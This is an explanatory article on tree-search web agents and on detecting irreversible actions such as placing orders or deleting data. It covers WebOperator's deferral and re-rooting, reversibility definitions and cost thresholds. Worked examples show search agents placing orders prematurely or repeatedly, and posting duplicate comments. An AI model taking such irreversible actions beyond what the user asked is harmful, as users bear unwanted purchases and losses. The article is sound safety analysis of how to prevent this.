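# Excluding irreversible actions from exploration in language-model agent search

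## How agents search by acting, and which actions break the search

A language-model agent is a program that lets a large language model (a system that generates text from a prompt) operate other software, such as a web browser, a spreadsheet or a command line. The program gives the model an observation, such as a screenshot with a list of the buttons on the page. The model outputs an action, such as a click on one of those buttons. The program performs the action and gives the model a new observation, and the cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is finished.

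Many agents take one action at a time and continue from the result. Others search by trying several actions from the same point, comparing the results, and going back to follow the best one. This fails when one of the tried actions places an order, sends a message or deletes a record, because going back does not undo these effects. Excluding irreversible actions from exploration means building the search so that it never tries such actions, or takes them only once, as a commitment. This requires a person or system to recognise them before they run. Missing an irreversible action lets the agent explore it, while wrongly excluding a harmless one loses part of the benefit of searching.

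### A small task, with and without search

*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) describes a task in which an agent must add two different types of canned fruit from the same brand to a shop's comparison list. The task comes from VisualWebArena, a benchmark of 910 tasks on self-hosted imitations of a classified-ads site, a forum and a shop. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o added the first can, went back to the home page and never reached the second. With tree search, the same model tried other routes, abandoned those that made no progress, and succeeded by adding the first can, typing a search query and adding the matching second can.

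The agent could take twelve types of action, including clicking, typing, scrolling, opening a URL, going back and stopping with an answer. These types don't separate harmless actions from serious ones, since clicking "Add to Compare" and clicking "Place Order" are the same type of action.

Tree search, the general method, tries several candidate actions from a state, scores them, and continues from the most promising state, which may be an earlier one. The states form a tree with the starting page at its root. The frontier is the queue of states or untried actions that the search picks from next. Backtracking means returning the environment to an earlier state to try another branch.

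### The 2024 algorithm, step by step

Koh and colleagues' algorithm is a best-first search, which always continues from the highest-scoring entry in the frontier. It limits the size of the search with a depth *d*, a branching factor *b* and a budget *c*. One search runs as follows.

1. Take the top state from the frontier (at the outset, the current page) and bring the browser to it.
2. Score that state with a value function, *v* = *f*(*I*, {*o*₁, …, *o*ₚ}), a number between 0 and 1. Here *I* is the user's instruction and the *o*'s are the pages seen on the way, up to and including the present one.
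3. If the score is the best so far, remember the state. Stop if the score passes a set threshold, or if the search has now scored *c* states.
4. Otherwise, unless the branch has reached depth *d*, ask the model for *b* candidate actions.
5. Execute each candidate, and put the state it leads to into the frontier, with the parent's score as its priority.
6. Return to step 1.

When the search stops, the agent goes to the best state it found and carries on from there.

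The program gets both candidate actions and scores by querying a model repeatedly. To choose candidates, it samples 20 replies and keeps the *b* most frequent actions. To score a state, it asks GPT-4o 20 times whether the screenshots show success (1), failure (0), or failure so far but on the right track (0.5), and averages the answers. The program adds each new state to the frontier with its parent's score because scoring it immediately would have required more backtracking, which was slow on the test sites.

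Backtracking was slow because the program had to reset the environment to the task's starting point, often the site's home page, and repeat every action that had led to the state it wanted. It stored a list of these actions for each state. The program did not rely on the browser's "back" button because that can lose the scroll position and any text typed into a form.

Koh and colleagues set the depth and branching factor to 5 and the search budget to 20, and let the agent take at most five actions per task. One search can still execute up to 95 candidate actions on the site, not counting replays, because it can expand 19 states with five candidates each before it stops on scoring the twentieth. Search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena and from 15.0% to 19.2% on the 812 tasks of WebArena, an older benchmark of the same kind. On a subset of 200 VisualWebArena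 tasks, the success rate rose with the budget, from 24.5% without search to 32.0% with a budget of 5 and 37.0% with a budget of 20. Replacing the model's scores with the benchmark's own evaluation raised the rate to 43.5%, so better scoring would have improved the results further.

These 2024 results have since been surpassed. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) reports 54.6% on WebArena with a search agent that also ran on GPT-4o. The 2024 results still establish that trying actions for real and looking at the outcome can improve an agent's choices. They don't show how much caution would lower an agent's success rate, because the agent was free to try whatever the model proposed.

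### Why a test site forgives what a live shop does not

Dihan and colleagues divide a website's state into persistent and temporary state. Persistent state outlasts the current page: server records, cookies, and data the site has stored in the browser. Temporary state is lost when the page reloads, such as the scroll position or text in an unsubmitted form. A state-changing action is one that alters persistent state. It is also irreversible if the agent cannot restore the previous state with the authority and tools it has.

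Reset and replay rebuilds temporary state well, but it doesn't restore persistent state unless the reset also covers the server. On WebArena and VisualWebArena, a full reset means restoring the Docker containers (packaged copies of a site's software and data) to their original condition. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) presents a common toolkit for testing web agents and automates this reset between agent runs, so one agent doesn't see a user biography that the previous agent edited.

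Going back to the home page in the middle of a search does not fully reset the site. Yu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *ExACT*, found this when they built a search agent for VisualWebArena. A page reached by backtracking was not always the page the agent had left, because the site kept things like the search history in its database. Page elements then had different identifiers, and stored actions pointed at the wrong ones. Persistent state therefore carries over between search branches even on a test site. There, it confuses the search and may cause the task to fail, but no real orders are shipped and the operator can restore the containers afterwards.

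Suppose a user of a live online shop has left three items in the basket and asks the agent to order them with the cheapest delivery. On the checkout page, the model proposes five candidate actions: choose standard delivery, choose collection, enter a voucher code, read the delivery terms, and click "Place Order". Step 5 of the algorithm executes all five. If the shop accepts the click on "Place Order", the agent has placed an order with whatever delivery option was preselected, while the search was still comparing alternatives.

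Going back to the home page does not cancel the order. The basket is also empty now, so the checkout page from which the other four candidates branched is gone. The frontier still holds those branches, but replaying their actions leads to an empty basket. The root of the tree, a home page with three items in the basket, no longer exists either. Dihan and colleagues make the general point that once persistent state changes, earlier states may be inconsistent with the current site, and resetting to the original root can be impossible or unsafe.

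The result is worse in a slightly different task, where the basket starts empty and the agent fills it during the search. The stored list of actions then contains every step needed to place the order: find the can, add it to the basket, check out, and click "Place Order". Under the algorithm as Koh and colleagues print it, the program performs that last click once when it expands the checkout page, again when it takes the resulting state from the frontier, and once more for every later state that it reaches through the order. Unless the shop catches the duplicates, backtracking places the same order several times.

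The agent may not notice any of this, because it sees the pages but not the database behind them. Two checkout pages can look identical even when the records behind them differ by one order. Koh and colleagues compute their scores from observations because the full state can include private database entries.

Tree search on the web has mostly been run in environments that can be reset. *Plan-MCTS* (2026) still runs WebArena locally in isolated containers, except for the map tasks, which call the live OpenStreetMap service. Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) describe real websites as unsafe to explore and hard to reset, and train their agents on automatically built clones instead.

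Containers do not fully solve the problem either, because restoring one to its initial state is easier than saving it partway through a task. *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* describes Docker containers as environments where programs cannot easily save and restore intermediate states, which often makes tree search unsuitable for coding agents. Koh and colleagues had named programming as one of the easier settings, arguing that an agent can always undo or reset its actions there. Both claims can be true, because a coding agent in a container can always start again, but doing so for every branch may take more time or compute than the search is worth.

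### Four remedies, none of them tested

Koh and colleagues discuss "destructive actions" in their limitations section. They use the term for actions that irreversibly change a website and are difficult to backtrack from, such as placing an order in a web shop. They write that real-world use will require restricting the search to non-destructive actions, and they sketch several ways to do this but test none of them.

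One proposal is to use a classifier, a model that predicts whether an action is destructive, and to stop the search from expanding the states concerned. Expanding a state means trying actions from it, so if the classifier only blocks expansion of the page that follows an order, the order has already been placed. The classifier has to run between steps 4 and 5, when the program has the list of candidate actions but has not yet run any of them.

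Designers can also write rules by hand for applications they know, for example by declaring certain pages off limits. Koh and colleagues expect such rules to be highly accurate, which seems reasonable for a company's own ordering system, but the rules don't help on an online shop the designer has never seen.

They also suggest training a world model, a simulator that predicts what an action would do, so that the search can use predictions instead of acting on the site.

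All three prevent an agent from finishing tasks that require placing an order, because the agent may never place one. A workable design must let the agent leave the search, take the action once, and continue from the result. The 2024 algorithm has no such step because it doesn't distinguish between trying an action and committing to it.

The remaining proposal is to build the restriction into the value function, so that dangerous actions get low scores. Koh and colleagues count this as an advantage of tree search over a simpler method, in which the agent makes several complete attempts at the task and keeps the one with the best score. Tree search scores states along the way and can abandon a branch early, whereas the simpler method scores an attempt only after the agent has finished it and placed any orders.

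A penalty applied along the way still comes too late, however, because the algorithm's value function scores a state from the pages seen so far, including the page that the latest action produced. For "Place Order", that page is the order confirmation, so a penalty can lower the branch's priority in the frontier but cannot prevent the purchase. The penalty also doesn't stop the search from going one step further. Unless the search has hit one of its limits, the algorithm expands a state immediately after scoring it, whatever the score. A low score only affects how soon the search returns to that state's children.

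A penalty can prevent an action only if the action is scored before it is executed, using the current page and the proposed action as input. Dihan and colleagues score candidates in this order. Scoring beforehand gives up what Koh and colleagues present as a strength of search, the agent's ability to judge an action by running it and looking at the result. The score is instead a guess based on a button's label and the page around it, though the agent has no better way to judge an irreversible action before committing to it.

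## Formal arguments: what counts as irreversible, and when exclusion pays

A program needs a definition of irreversibility to classify "Place Order" before an agent clicks it. Five properties are relevant, and papers and software documentation often conflate them. To distinguish them, we can model an action *a* as a function that turns a state *s* into a new state *a*(*s*), where "state" means persistent state, such as the shop's records, other people's inboxes and the user's bank balance.

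- A read-only action changes nothing: *a*(*s*) = *s* for every state.
- An idempotent action has the same effect whether the agent takes it once or twice: *a*(*a*(*s*)) = *a*(*s*).
- A reversible action has a way back: some sequence of further actions leads from *a*(*s*) to *s*.
- A compensable action has no way back to *s*, but some sequence leads to a state that the user accepts instead, such as a refund less a fee.
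- An irreversible action has no way back to *s*. Strictly, this includes compensable actions, whose damage has a known price.

| Action | Read-only? | Idempotent? | Can the agent undo it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open the order history | yes | yes | nothing to undo |
| Set delivery to "collection" | no | yes | yes, by choosing the old option again |
| Add one can to the basket | no | no | yes, by removing it |
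| Buy a ticket with a cancellation fee | no | no | no, but it can compensate |
| Delete the only copy of a record | no | yes | no |
| Send a message | no | no | no |

Idempotence matters when a search backtracks by replaying stored steps, because replaying a deletion does no further damage, while replaying an order places it twice. But idempotence doesn't make the first deletion safe. In HTTP, for example, the DELETE method is defined as idempotent but not "safe".

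### Reversibility in planning

Automated planning is a branch of AI that computes sequences of actions from a formal description of what each action requires and changes. *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility* (Chrpa, Faber and Morak, 2021) calls an action reversible over a set of states if, whenever the agent takes it in one of those states, some sequence of actions leads back to that state. The sequence may differ from state to state. If one sequence works for all of them, the action is uniformly reversible. If the set contains every state in which the agent can take the action, it is universally reversible. An action is universally irreversible if no sequence undoes it in any state. Many actions are reversible in some states but not in others.

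Their example is a truck that drives from A to B on a one-way road. If other roads lead from B to C and from C to A, driving along them undoes the trip. If no route leads back, the trip is universally irreversible. If trucks may only enter free locations, the detour works when C is free, so whether the trip can be undone depends on the state as well as the action. Similarly, a shop may allow an order to be cancelled until the parcel ships. A detector that uses only the button's label cannot distinguish these cases.

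Whether an action is irreversible also depends on which other actions are available. Deleting a record is irreversible for an agent that can't restore a backup, even if an administrator can.

Uniformity matters because a designer can list uniform reversals in a table in advance. For example, the table can pair "add one can" with "remove one can". Overwriting a user's biography has no fixed reversal, so the agent can restore the old text only if it saved that text before acting.

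Checking whether an action is reversible is computationally hard even with a complete formal description. Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2020) showed in *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* that the general problem is at least as hard as planning itself when the reverse sequence may have any length. Requiring one short sequence that works in every state makes the problem easier, but Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021) note in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* that it remains NP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases. An agent on an unfamiliar website also lacks the formal description that these results assume.

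### The taxonomy of "Revisable by Design"

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, apply similar ideas to language-model agents. They study users who change their instructions while the agent is working, and ask how much of the finished work the agent can take back. They sort actions into four classes:

- Idempotent: the action does not modify the world. Examples are reading a file and querying a database.
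- Reversible: an exact inverse exists. Examples are creating a file, which deletion undoes, and setting a flag, which unsetting undoes.
- Compensable: no exact inverse exists, but a follow-up leaves the world acceptable. Examples are an email followed by a correction, and a booking cancelled for a fee.
- Irreversible: no compensation exists, or it costs too much. Examples are a settled payment and the deletion of unique data without a backup.

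If the user's new instructions conflict with an earlier action, undoing an idempotent action takes no work, and undoing a reversible one takes the work of running its inverse. A compensable action causes some loss that no algorithm can avoid. After an irreversible action, the agent cannot fully satisfy the new instructions.

Zhai and colleagues define an idempotent action in words as one that leaves the world unchanged, and in symbols as one for which executing it twice equals executing it once. These conditions are not equivalent. Deleting record 17 satisfies the formula, because a second deletion changes nothing, but the first deletion does change the world. The formula therefore makes the deletion idempotent, with an undo cost of zero, although the paper itself lists such deletions as irreversible. The class described in words is "read-only", and its formula should be that executing the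 action equals doing nothing. The paper's cost results rely on the condition in words, so the correction does not affect them. However, a detector built on the original formula would let a search explore deletions.

The two ideas conflict beyond this one example. Suppose an idempotent action changes state *s* into a different state *t*, and the agent can take it again in *t*, where it does nothing. A uniform reverse sequence would have to lead from *t* to *s* to undo the first execution, and from *t* to *t* to undo the second. No sequence can do both, so an idempotent action that changes something and can be repeated is never universally and uniformly reversible.

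The flag in the reversible class illustrates this. If the flag was already set, setting and then unsetting it does not restore its original value. The agent can still undo the action if it records the flag's value beforehand, but Zhai and colleagues' formula requires a single inverse that works in every state.

They also tested how much class labels help an agent that already has them. In simulated tasks such as planning an event, an agent running on DeepSeek-V3 had already taken a compensable action when the user made a revision that contradicted it. One method went back only as far as the earliest conflicting action and discarded 0.78 finished steps per run. Starting from scratch discarded 11.41, with similar quality (3.07 against 3.17 on a five-point scale). The benchmark supplied the labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent could have worked them out itself.

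### Reversible at what price

The border between "compensable" and "irreversible" depends on what the user will accept and pay, so *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses a graded score. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) formally defines the cost of reversing an action. It builds on *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions* (Med, Chrpa and colleagues), which extended the planning definitions of reversibility to actions with several possible outcomes. An action is weakly reversible if, after each outcome, some path might lead back to the state before the action. It is strongly reversible if the agent has a policy that is guaranteed to lead back eventually, assuming that every possible outcome of an action occurs at some point if the action is repeated indefinitely.

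Canonaco and colleagues illustrate the cost of undoing actions with a shopping agent. Every action costs 1 except returning an item, which costs 10. Adding an item to the basket costs at most 1 to undo. Undoing an order means getting back to a full basket. Before the parcel ships, the agent must cancel the order, search for the item and add it again, which costs 3. After shipping, the agent must return the item instead of cancelling, which raises the cost to 12. Both figures assume that the item is still available. Each time it sells out before the agent can add it again, the agent must repeat the search, so the worst-case cost has no upper limit. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent should ask a person before taking an action whose worst-case cost has no acceptable bound.

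Whether an action counts as reversible depends partly on how the state is defined. The order is reversible in this model because the states record only the stage of the purchase. If they also recorded the user's bank balance and the shop kept a fee, the order would only be compensable.

Canonaco and colleagues ran their tests on 1,871 actions from planning benchmarks. The tests certified 900 as at least weakly reversible, but found a finite worst-case cost for only 383 of those 900. They certified 158 as irreversible and left 813, or 43%, unclassified. Each action came with a complete formal description, so we should expect a detector that sees only a web page to leave many cases uncertain too.

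### Why the agent cannot find out by trying

An agent cannot, in general, rely on experience to learn which actions are irreversible. One reason comes from the study of online search, in which an agent discovers the results of its actions only by taking them. Weinman's course page *Online Search* quotes a textbook's statement that "no algorithm can avoid dead ends in all state spaces", where a dead end is a state from which the agent can no longer reach its goal.

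Two sites could show identical pages with two buttons whose icons the agent has never seen. On the first site, the left button saves a draft and the right one deletes the account. On the second, the buttons are swapped. An agent with a fixed rule for choosing a button presses the same one on both sites, and so deletes the account on one of them. Choosing at random doesn't solve this, because if the agent presses left with probability *q*, it deletes the account with probability 1 − *q* on the first site and *q* on the second, and at least one of these is 50% or more. Pressing neither button is safe, but leaves the draft unsaved.

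In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call their version of this problem "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which. They group solutions by what each assumes. One kind assumes that the agent can recover from every error, for example because someone resets the environment, as on WebArena. Others give the agent prior knowledge or let it ask for help.

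Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in the worst case, an agent must either ask its mentor for help constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, even if the mentor never would. If the mentor's behaviour follows a learnable pattern and advice about one situation carries over to similar ones, the agent can ask ever more rarely while its total risk approaches the mentor's. For a web agent, the second condition requires pages that look alike to behave alike, so it fails when two identical buttons have different effects.

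The dead-end argument covers every possible environment, including perverse ones, but real shops label their buttons so that customers can predict what will happen. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) makes the same point about exploration in general, noting that someone who knows very little about tigers can still tell that buying a book about them is safer than buying a tiger. The argument therefore leaves open the possibility that detectors work, but it shows that their information must come from somewhere other than trying the action, such as a designer's rules, a tool's declared label, a model's training data or a person.

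*Avoiding Dead Ends in Real-Time Heuristic Search* (Cserna, Doyle and colleagues, 2018) presents search methods that use such information. The user supplies a test that marks certain states as safe, such as those in which a car is at a standstill. The search looks ahead and prefers actions from which it has found a path to a safe state. In simulated traffic and on racetracks, conventional search kept crashing even when it could examine 1,000 states before each decision, and the new methods did much better. A detector that recognises only some dead ends gives a weaker guarantee, because the agent can still enter the ones it misses. These agents had the rules of their simulated worlds, so they could predict the result of an action without taking it, which a web agent usually cannot do.

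A detector for web search must therefore classify actions that nobody has yet tried in the current state. It also needs a default for unfamiliar actions. A list of forbidden actions lets the search explore unlisted actions, while a list of permitted actions excludes them.

### When to exclude an action

Such a judgment will rarely be certain, so the designer needs a rule for acting on a probability. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general principle of choosing the option with the lowest expected cost, even if this means acting as though the less likely possibility were true. For example, a bank can reasonably refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

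Let *p* be the probability that an action is irreversible, *H* the harm of exploring it in that case, and *V* the value of exploring it if it is harmless. Give exclusion a value of zero. Exploring then has an expected value of

(1 − *p*)*V* − *pH*.

Exclusion is better when this is negative, that is, when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*V*. Solving for *p* gives

*p* > *V* / (*V* + *H*).

If *V* = 1 and *H* = 99, the threshold is 1%. The search should exclude an action with a 2% chance of harm, because exploring it has an expected gain of 0.98 and an expected loss of 1.98. If *H* equals *V*, the threshold rises to 50%.

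A ratio of 99 to 1 is plausible for shopping. On Koh and colleagues' subset of 200 tasks, search with a budget of 20 raised the success rate by 12.5 percentage points. If the agent tried 25 actions per task, each contributed half a percentage point on average, which is worth 5 pence to a user who values the finished task at £10. A mistaken order that costs £4.95 to send back loses 99 times what the average action gains. *V* seems to shrink as a search grows, since the first 5 units of budget added 7.5 points and the next 15 added 5. If so, the threshold should become stricter late in a search.

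Elkan warns against measuring costs from different baselines. Here, that would mean counting *V* twice, as a gain when the search explores a harmless action and as a loss when it excludes one. The threshold would then rise from 1% to about 2%.

The rule also requires *p* to be a real probability, which is hard to ensure at such a low threshold. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the actions a detector passes are irreversible, a tester would need to check about 300 of them and find none irreversible. A detector's scores also depend on its training data, and Elkan shows how to correct them when the proportion of irreversible actions changes but nothing else does. If half the training examples were irreversible but only 5% of the actions in a search are, a score of 50% corresponds to a true probability of 5%. The 1% threshold then corresponds to a score of about 16%.

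Some designs add a third option, which is to ask the user. *CATWAY* (2026), a method for robots, chooses between executing, asking and refusing by comparing their expected costs. Suppose asking costs *q* and always brings a correct answer. Asking is then worth (1 − *p*)*V* − *q*, so it can only beat exclusion if *q* is less than *V*. Interrupting a user is hard to justify for 5 pence of search value, but easier to justify once, before the agent commits to the order, because the whole £10 task is then at stake. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) describes a gate that compares the expected loss with the cost of abstaining and separately limits the probability of serious harm. This limit helps when nobody can estimate *H* well.

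The rule applies to exploration only, not to an order that the agent places once, as a commitment.

### How search multiplies misses

A detector that seems accurate on single actions can still fail often during a search, because a search tries so many. Suppose a search proposes 100 candidates and would execute every one that the detector passes. Suppose also that 5% of them are irreversible, a figure chosen for illustration. Recall is the share of irreversible actions that the detector catches. With *N* candidates, a share *r* of them irreversible and a recall of *R*, the expected number of missed irreversible actions is

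*N* × *r* × (1 − *R*).

A recall of 95% gives 100 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 misses per search on average. If the candidates are independent, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − (1 − 0.0025)¹⁰⁰, or about 22%. A recall of 60% gives an average of 2 misses. The detector would need a recall of about 99.8% to bring the chance of any miss down to 1%.

Recall alone is a poor target because a detector that excludes every action has perfect recall. The next table also accounts for needless exclusions, assuming that each detector wrongly excludes 10% of harmless actions and that *V* = 1 and *H* = 99.

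| Detector | Expected misses | Chance of at least one | Harmless actions explored | Net value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5 | 99% | 95 | −400 |
| 60% recall | 2 | 87% | 85.5 | −112.5 |
| 95% recall | 0.25 | 22% | 85.5 | +60.75 |
| Excludes everything | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

With 60% recall, the agent would do better not to search. Under these assumptions, searching becomes worthwhile at a recall of about 83%.

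Independence is the least realistic assumption. The same "Place Order" button can appear in several branches, and a detector that misjudges it once will probably misjudge it again. In the extreme case, all five irreversible candidates are the same button, and a detector with 95% recall misses all five 5% of the time and otherwise catches them all. It still averages 0.25 misses, but the chance of any miss falls from 22% to 5%, and a failure now means five orders. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, found that errors are linked in this way across the steps of real agent runs. Reliable confidence scores for single steps therefore can't simply be combined into a reliable estimate for the whole run.

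The calculation also assumes that every miss does the same harm. This is reasonable for repeated orders, but deleting the same record a second time does no further harm, so idempotence does help in that case. The calculation also leaves out the damage that a missed order does to the other branches of the search. Finally, it keeps the share of irreversible candidates at 5% throughout, but a shopping agent is more likely to encounter them near the checkout, and a value function that rewards progress will tend to steer the agent there.

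## Search agents tested on web benchmarks

Even an agent that recognises "Place Order" before clicking it needs a rule for what to do with the button. There are three main designs:

- Exclusion: the search never tries an action that the detector has flagged. If the task requires an order, the agent places it after leaving the search.
- Deferral: a flagged action stays in the frontier, but the search prefers safe actions until they run out or look much less promising.
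- Re-rooting: the agent executes the flagged action once, discards the search tree and starts a new one from the resulting page.

Exclusion prevents the agent from placing orders early as long as the detector works, while deferral only makes early orders less likely. Re-rooting doesn't prevent the first order, but it stops the agent from returning to pages that the order has made obsolete and from clicking the order button again on the way.

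An agent can combine deferral with re-rooting, because deferral applies before the click and re-rooting applies after it. WebOperator, by Dihan and colleagues, uses both. Its detector flags any action that may alter persistent state, including actions the agent could undo, such as adding a can to the basket.

### How WebOperator chooses an action

WebOperator scores candidate actions before executing them, so it needs to execute only the one it selects. With a limit of 20 steps, it executes at most 20 selected actions per task, not counting replays.

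1. The program gives the model three different prompts about the current page, and each produces one candidate action. The prompts vary in how much of the agent's history they include, for example.
2. The model scores each candidate against a checklist of milestones that it wrote at the start, such as "select the cheapest delivery". For each of the *L* items, it estimates the probability that the item is complete ("Yes") or under way ("In Progress"). The score is *r* = (1/*L*) × Σ [P(Yes) + 0.5 × P(In Progress)].
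3. The program merges identical candidates and adds up their scores. Two proposals of the same click at 0.4 each become one at 0.8, which beats a single proposal at 0.5.
4. The candidates join the frontier, and the program selects one action from it.
5. If that action belongs to an earlier page, the agent tries to return there. If it can't, the program drops the action and selects another.
6. The agent executes the action. If this changed persistent state, the program re-roots the tree.

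In step 4, the program takes a safe action if there is one, however low its score, as long as the frontier holds no more than four actions (the limit used in the experiments) and at most one of them is flagged. Otherwise, it takes the first suitable action in the queue, even if that action is flagged. The pseudocode doesn't specify how the program sorts the queue, but it probably sorts by score. The pseudocode includes a procedure for skipping flagged actions to find safe ones, which would be pointless if safe actions always came first.

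If so, deferral is weaker than it seems. Each step can add three actions and removes only one, so the frontier can exceed four as early as the second step. From then on, a flagged action with a high enough score can come before safe ones. A stricter rule would also have a drawback, because an agent with 20 steps could use them all on unpromising links and never place the order.

Priorities also change as the task progresses. The program holds back proposals to stop and answer until the model has made enough of them. Once the agent has executed a set number of state-changing actions, the program ranks stopping above executing another.

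If the frontier is still over its limit after a selection, the program prunes it and keeps only the highest-scoring flagged action. Dihan and colleagues reason that executing one flagged action resets the tree, which would discard the others anyway. This makes sense when the flagged actions are two ways of placing the same order, but some tasks need two flagged actions in sequence. If "Place Order" outscores "Save new address", the program drops the address change, which should have come first. The agent can then change the address only if the model proposes it again.

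After each action, WebOperator checks the browser's network traffic for signs that data on the server changed. If it finds them, it marks all earlier states as invalid, empties the frontier and makes the current page the new root. It also lowers the frontier's limit by one, so the search narrows after each such change. If a flagged action turns out to be harmless, WebOperator keeps the old tree.

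### An order placed too early

These rules interact in the earlier shopping task of ordering three items with the cheapest delivery. Suppose the shop has preselected express delivery for £8, but standard delivery costs £3. We assume the choice stays in the unsent form until the customer orders, so changing it alters only temporary state. The scores are invented for illustration.

The agent starts on the home page, opens the basket and goes to the checkout. At each of the first two pages, the model proposed three actions and the agent took one, so four unused links remain in the frontier. At the checkout, two prompts propose "Place Order" with a score of 0.4 each, and the third proposes standard delivery with a score of 0.6. After merging, the frontier looks like this:

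| Action | Proposed on | Flagged? | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Place Order | checkout | yes | 0.8 |
| Choose standard delivery | checkout | no | 0.6 |
| Open delivery information | home page | no | 0.3 |
| Open account | home page | no | 0.2 |
| Open voucher page | basket | no | 0.2 |
| Open wish list | basket | no | 0.1 |

The frontier holds six actions, two more than its limit, so the program takes the one with the highest score. The agent orders with express delivery and the user overpays by £5, even though the detector recognised the button. Merging contributed to the mistake because agreement between prompts made placing the order look more urgent than the choice that should have come first.

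Re-rooting then empties the frontier and makes the confirmation page the new root. The agent can find the four linked pages again in a few steps, but it permanently loses the option of choosing standard delivery because the checkout no longer has a basket to process. It may be able to cancel the order, refill the basket and place a second order, but this requires more state-changing actions and the shop may charge a fee.

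If two fewer links had been left over, the frontier would have held four actions, only one of them flagged, and the agent would have chosen standard delivery first. On the updated checkout page, the model would propose "Place Order" again, so the frontier would contain two versions of the same click, one with express delivery and one with standard. The program would take whichever scored higher. The checklist should help, because only the standard-delivery click completes the item about cheap delivery.

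An agent that used exclusion would keep both versions out of the frontier. It would finish comparing delivery options, leave the search and place one order. It would still have to decide when it had compared enough, but it could make that decision once and ask the user to confirm it.

### What the success rates show

WebOperator solved 54.6% of WebArena's 812 tasks with a budget of 20 steps, and 24.4%, 42.7% and 48.4% with budgets of 5, 10 and 15. Dihan and colleagues compare their result with those of earlier tree-search agents, the best of which, WebPilot, solved 37.2%. They took the earlier figures from the original papers, which define the search budget differently. WebOperator's prompts also include examples from earlier runs on copies of the same sites. ScribeAgent, which doesn't use tree search, solved 53.0%, about 13 fewer tasks than WebOperator. WebOperator's overall score is therefore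 weak evidence of how much handling irreversible actions helps.

Dihan and colleagues also tested WebOperator on 129 tasks from WebVoyager, a benchmark that uses live websites. WebOperator solved 63.6%, compared with 48.8% for AgentOccam, an agent without tree search. However, 83 of the tasks were on Wolfram Alpha, Hugging Face, Google Search and arXiv, where users mostly look things up, and only three were on Amazon or Booking.

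An ablation study on 155 WebArena tasks provides more relevant evidence. It adds an agent's components one at a time and measures the success rate after each addition. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of tasks, and each row includes one more component than the row above.

| Configuration | All (155) | Success rate | Reddit (19) | Map (26) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
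| Several candidates, no tree search | 85 | 54.84% | 12 | 16 |
| Naive tree search | 80 | 51.61% | 8 | 16 |
| Destruction handling and checkpoints | 80 | 51.61% | 12 | 12 |
| Selection heuristic | 91 | 58.71% | 13 | 15 |
| Speculative backtracking | 93 | 60.00% | 15 | 15 |

Adding naive tree search made the agent worse. Four of the five tasks it lost were on the Reddit-style forum, where users post, vote and subscribe. These actions change persistent state, so a search that relies on always being able to return to an earlier state should do badly there.

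The next row adds the handling of state-changing actions together with checkpoints, which are pages the agent can return to by opening their address. The total didn't change, because the agent regained the four forum tasks it had lost but lost four on the map site. The gain on the forum is what we would expect if re-rooting worked. The loss on the map site must come from something else, because that site is read-only and the agent has no reason to re-root there. Possible causes include false alarms, problems with checkpoints and ordinary variation between runs.

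If ordinary variation can explain the loss of four tasks on the map site, it can also explain the gain of four on the forum. Suppose four forum tasks switched from failure to success and none switched the other way. If gains and losses were equally likely, all four changes would go in the same direction one time in eight (2 × ½⁴). If some forum tasks also switched from success to failure, the evidence for a real gain is even weaker. Even a real gain might be due to checkpoints, which were introduced at the same step.

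Dihan and colleagues correctly write that destruction handling and the selection heuristic together raised performance to 58.71%, but the whole increase came at the second of the two steps. That step added 11 successful tasks, the largest gain in the study. It defers flagged actions, which may have helped, but it also delays stopping and changes how the search ranks everything else. Three of the 11 tasks were on the map site, which had no irreversible actions to defer.

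The strength of the evidence for this step depends on how many tasks changed outcome. Eleven gains and no losses would happen by chance about 0.1% of the time, while twenty gains and nine losses, which give the same net gain, would happen about 6% of the time.

The finished search agent solved eight more of the 155 tasks than the version without tree search. The simplest agent in the study, which proposed one action at a time, solved 74. Better action proposals therefore mattered at least as much as search. A clearer test of destruction handling would compare the finished agent with a version lacking only deferral or only re-rooting, running each several times on tasks that require changing something.

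### Does a second tab make replay safe?

The last component in the table, speculative backtracking, replays stored actions in a second browser tab. The agent compares what it sees there with its records of the first visit. If they don't match, it closes the tab and stays where it was. Dihan and colleagues describe this as a "reliable backup" for cases where the detector misses a destructive action.

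It can't prevent the first execution, because the agent only replays actions it has already taken. It also doesn't make the replay harmless, because both tabs send requests to the same server. Clicking "Place Order" in the second tab places a real order, and closing the tab doesn't cancel it.

Comparing pages can sometimes prevent a duplicate order. The first order empties the basket, so the second tab shows a different checkout page. According to the paper's main text, the agent compares the pages before each stored action, in which case it would detect the empty basket and stop. In the pseudocode, it compares them after the action, which could be too late. Checkpoints can also help if the order confirmation has its own address and survives a reload, because the agent can then return to it without clicking "Place Order" again.

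Duplicate forum comments are harder to prevent. Suppose the agent posts a comment and the site shows it in the thread without changing the page's address. The resulting page can't be a checkpoint, because a checkpoint's address must differ from that of the page before it. To return to the resulting page, the agent has to post the comment again. The program compares only the part of the page around the element it is about to use, and the comment box may look the same as before. The second tab may therefore pass the comparison, letting the agent post a duplicate.

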